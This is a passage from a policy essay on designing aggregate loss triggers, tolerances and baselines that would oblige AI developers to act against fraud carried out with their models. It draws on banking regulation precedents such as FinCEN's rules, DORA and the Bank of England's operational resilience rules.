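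A trigger that fails because the total is split among developers is easier to repair. It can apply to the combined total and place duties on every developer with, say, at least 5% of it. In the example, each of the three developers has a third, so all three must act. If ten developers had equal shares, all ten would have to act, because each would have 10%.

To see the combined total, a regulator or an independent body would have to match the banks' records with the developers'. One way would be to pass reported scam messages to the developers, who could check whether their models had written them. The regulator or body would match only some of the cases and have to estimate the rest. Losses from misuse of downloaded models could also count towards the total, even though no developer would have an account to close.

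Adding up the developers' own figures would count some thefts more than once, because some thieves use models from more than one developer. If half of the 400,000 thefts involved two developers' models, the developers would report 600,000 thefts between them, and the total would appear to be $3 billion. The body should therefore take the total from the banks and use the developers' records only to divide it among them.

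Once total losses reach the limit, the developers might first have to file a joint report within 30 days that identifies the method and each developer's share. Those with large shares would then have a fixed time to reduce the losses from that method. Higher totals would trigger stricter duties.

### An alarm that never stops

If the fraud trade continues at a steady pace, its twelve-month total stays at $2 billion and the trigger remains met indefinitely, so officials soon learn to ignore it. For lasting harms like this, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances, which are stated rates or amounts of continuing harm above which someone must act. They think the useful signal is an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, since everyone already knows that the harm exists.

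They would introduce tolerances in three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm.
2. Monitor those categories continuously. Developers' current figures are occasional research results.
3. Set the levels that require a response, such as a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a stated period, or the crossing of a fixed line.

If developers start monitoring before they agree on categories, each will set its own baseline and nobody will be able to compare the results. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks could monitor their operational risks against tolerances only after they had agreed on types of event and reported them consistently. They also warn that reliable baselines would need sustained data collection and probably data from several developers.

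The main precedents come from finance. The Bank of England's rules on operational resilience assume that failures will happen and require firms to set impact tolerances in advance, defining the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for instance, that customers could manage without its payment service for one day but not for two. The Seoul commitments also asked AI companies to decide in advance how much is too much.

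But a disruption ends when the bank restores the service, while fraud has no such end. Comparing fraud losses with a baseline, a practice Gomez and colleagues also cite, is a closer match. Firms also set their own impact tolerances, which suits banks better than AI developers. A bank that sets its tolerance too high risks losing the customers who suffer from the failure. The victims of fraud are mostly not the developer's customers, so the developer has less reason to set a strict tolerance, and a regulator should set it instead.

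A trigger that responds only to change treats the existing level of harm as acceptable. If thieves already take $2 billion a year when monitoring begins, they can go on doing so without setting off an alert. The drafter therefore needs both a ceiling on losses and an alert for increases. Above the ceiling, developers would have a continuing duty to reduce the losses and report every quarter. They would trigger a new alert only if the losses rose by, say, another 25%.

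She also has to decide when the duty ends. If developers halved the thefts overnight, the twelve-month total would take a year to fall to $1 billion, because it would still include the earlier thefts. Even if the thefts stopped altogether, it would take six months. A fairer rule would end the duty once monthly losses had stayed below $83 million, a twelfth of the limit, for three months in a row.

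### How gradual growth escapes a moving baseline

Suppose monitoring finds 100 cases of fraud a month, and an alert is due when a month's figure is more than 30% above the baseline. Cases then grow by 2% a month. After a year there are

100 × 1.02¹² ≈ 127 cases a month.

Whether anyone receives an alert depends entirely on the baseline.

| Baseline | Increase over the baseline after a year | Alert |
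|---|---|---|
| The previous month | 2% | Never |
| The average of the previous twelve months | 13% | Never |
| The same month a year earlier | 27% | Never |
| Fixed at 100 | 27%, and still rising | Month 14 |

With the fixed baseline, the alert comes in month 14, when the figure rises to about 132 from about 129 the month before. The three moving baselines rise with the harm, so the gap between them and the current figure stops growing. After five years at the same pace, there would be about 328 cases a month, more than three times the original number, and none of the moving baselines would have produced an alert.

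Comparison with the same month a year earlier is the most deceptive of these, because it looks like a sensible correction for seasonal changes. It misses steady growth of up to about 2.2% a month. A moving baseline can still detect a sudden wave of incidents, so it is worth keeping as a second alert.

A fixed baseline eventually becomes out of date as a developer gains users. Publishing the rate per million users alongside the total would show how much of a rise in cases came from that growth. But the alert should still depend on the total, because an increase in victims matters even if the rate stays the same. The regulator could let the baseline fall automatically when cases fall, but let it rise only after a published decision that gives reasons, so that someone has to accept the higher level of harm openly.

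### Privacy and blame

Developers have to watch their users more closely the more a rule depends on counting misuse, and most of the people whose conversations they examined would be honest. For the developer with 50 million accounts, 4,000 of them used for fraud, a detection program that wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag about 50,000 honest accounts. Even if the program caught every fraudulent account, more than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to innocent people.

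Counting requires less intrusion than catching each offender. The auditor in the four-level scheme examined a random tenth of the accounts, which would reduce the number of honest users flagged to about 5,000. Linking incidents by method also intrudes less than linking them by gang, because adding up one gang's thefts at several companies requires identifying its members at each one, while a total for one method can be compiled without names. FinCEN told banks to match the extent of their monitoring to their risk, and the same principle would spare users of a model that only translates menus. Other users would still lose some privacy, which would be hard to justify for a harm that rarely hurts anyone.

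An aggregate trigger gives developers a duty to act, which is different from guilt for the crime. A bank that reports a customer's split deposits has done what the law requires, and only the customer has broken it. Developers can also object that the trigger blames them for what criminals do, since a popular model will attract more thieves than an obscure one even if its safeguards are better, but the same distinction applies. So does DORA's reason for adding recurring incidents. The ten-thousandth theft by a method the developer already knew about is much better evidence of carelessness than one theft by a new method.

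The drafter can write that difference into the trigger. Every theft would count toward a duty to report, but only thefts by methods the developer had known about, or should have known about, for at least 60 days would count toward the stricter duties. The developer would then answer for its response to the thieves, which it can control. This would not fully meet the objection if the duty was to withdraw a function, because the developer would lose income however hard it had tried. That is a reason to reserve withdrawal for very large totals.

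### Competitors' data and small developers

A combined total requires rival companies to share information about their users and failures. The companies may fear that sharing would reveal trade secrets or break competition law. Banks compete too, but American policy now encourages them to share information about fraud. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), FinCEN has issued guidance on how financial institutions can share this information in real time.

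AI developers would need to share less for a trigger than for an investigation. Each could send its figures to the independent body, which would publish only whether the total had passed the limit. If the body published the total and there were only two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Stopping a gang that uses several models would require developers to share account details, which legislators would have to authorise separately. A voluntary arrangement would be weaker, because the developer with the most fraud would have the strongest reason to stay out.

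Small developers present a harder problem because they can't afford a fraud team and their figures vary too much for a percentage alert. If a developer averages 100 independent cases a month, chance alone will push the figure more than 30% above average roughly once in 50 years. If it averages ten, this will happen about one month in seven, so small developers would often have to explain random variation.

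DORA exempts microenterprises from its rule on recurring incidents. If an AI rule had a similar exemption, thieves could switch to models from exempt developers. If 100 small developers each accounted for $5 million of the fraud trade, their combined $500 million would be a quarter of the total, but none would come near a 5% share. A better rule would excuse them from continuous monitoring but still require them to report one figure a year. If the exempt developers' combined share passed 10%, the regulator could lower the size limit for the exemption.

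Regulators can also adjust a threshold for a place or a period without changing it for everyone. FinCEN requires businesses such as currency exchanges and money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 upwards, instead of only those above $10,000. Each order lasts at most 180 days, and the current one ends on 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report transactions that seem designed to stay under $1,000, since customers can try to evade the lower threshold too. If voice fraud suddenly spread in one language, an AI regulator could similarly lower the threshold for that method for six months.

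The Treasury is considering higher thresholds for ordinary reports, partly to reduce the burden on small local banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). It may also consider how long a bank has known a customer. After decades of tracking cash transactions, the American government still hasn't settled how many reports are worth having. Anyone drafting a new AI trigger should expect to get the first limit wrong and set a date for reviewing it against the reports that someone actually used.
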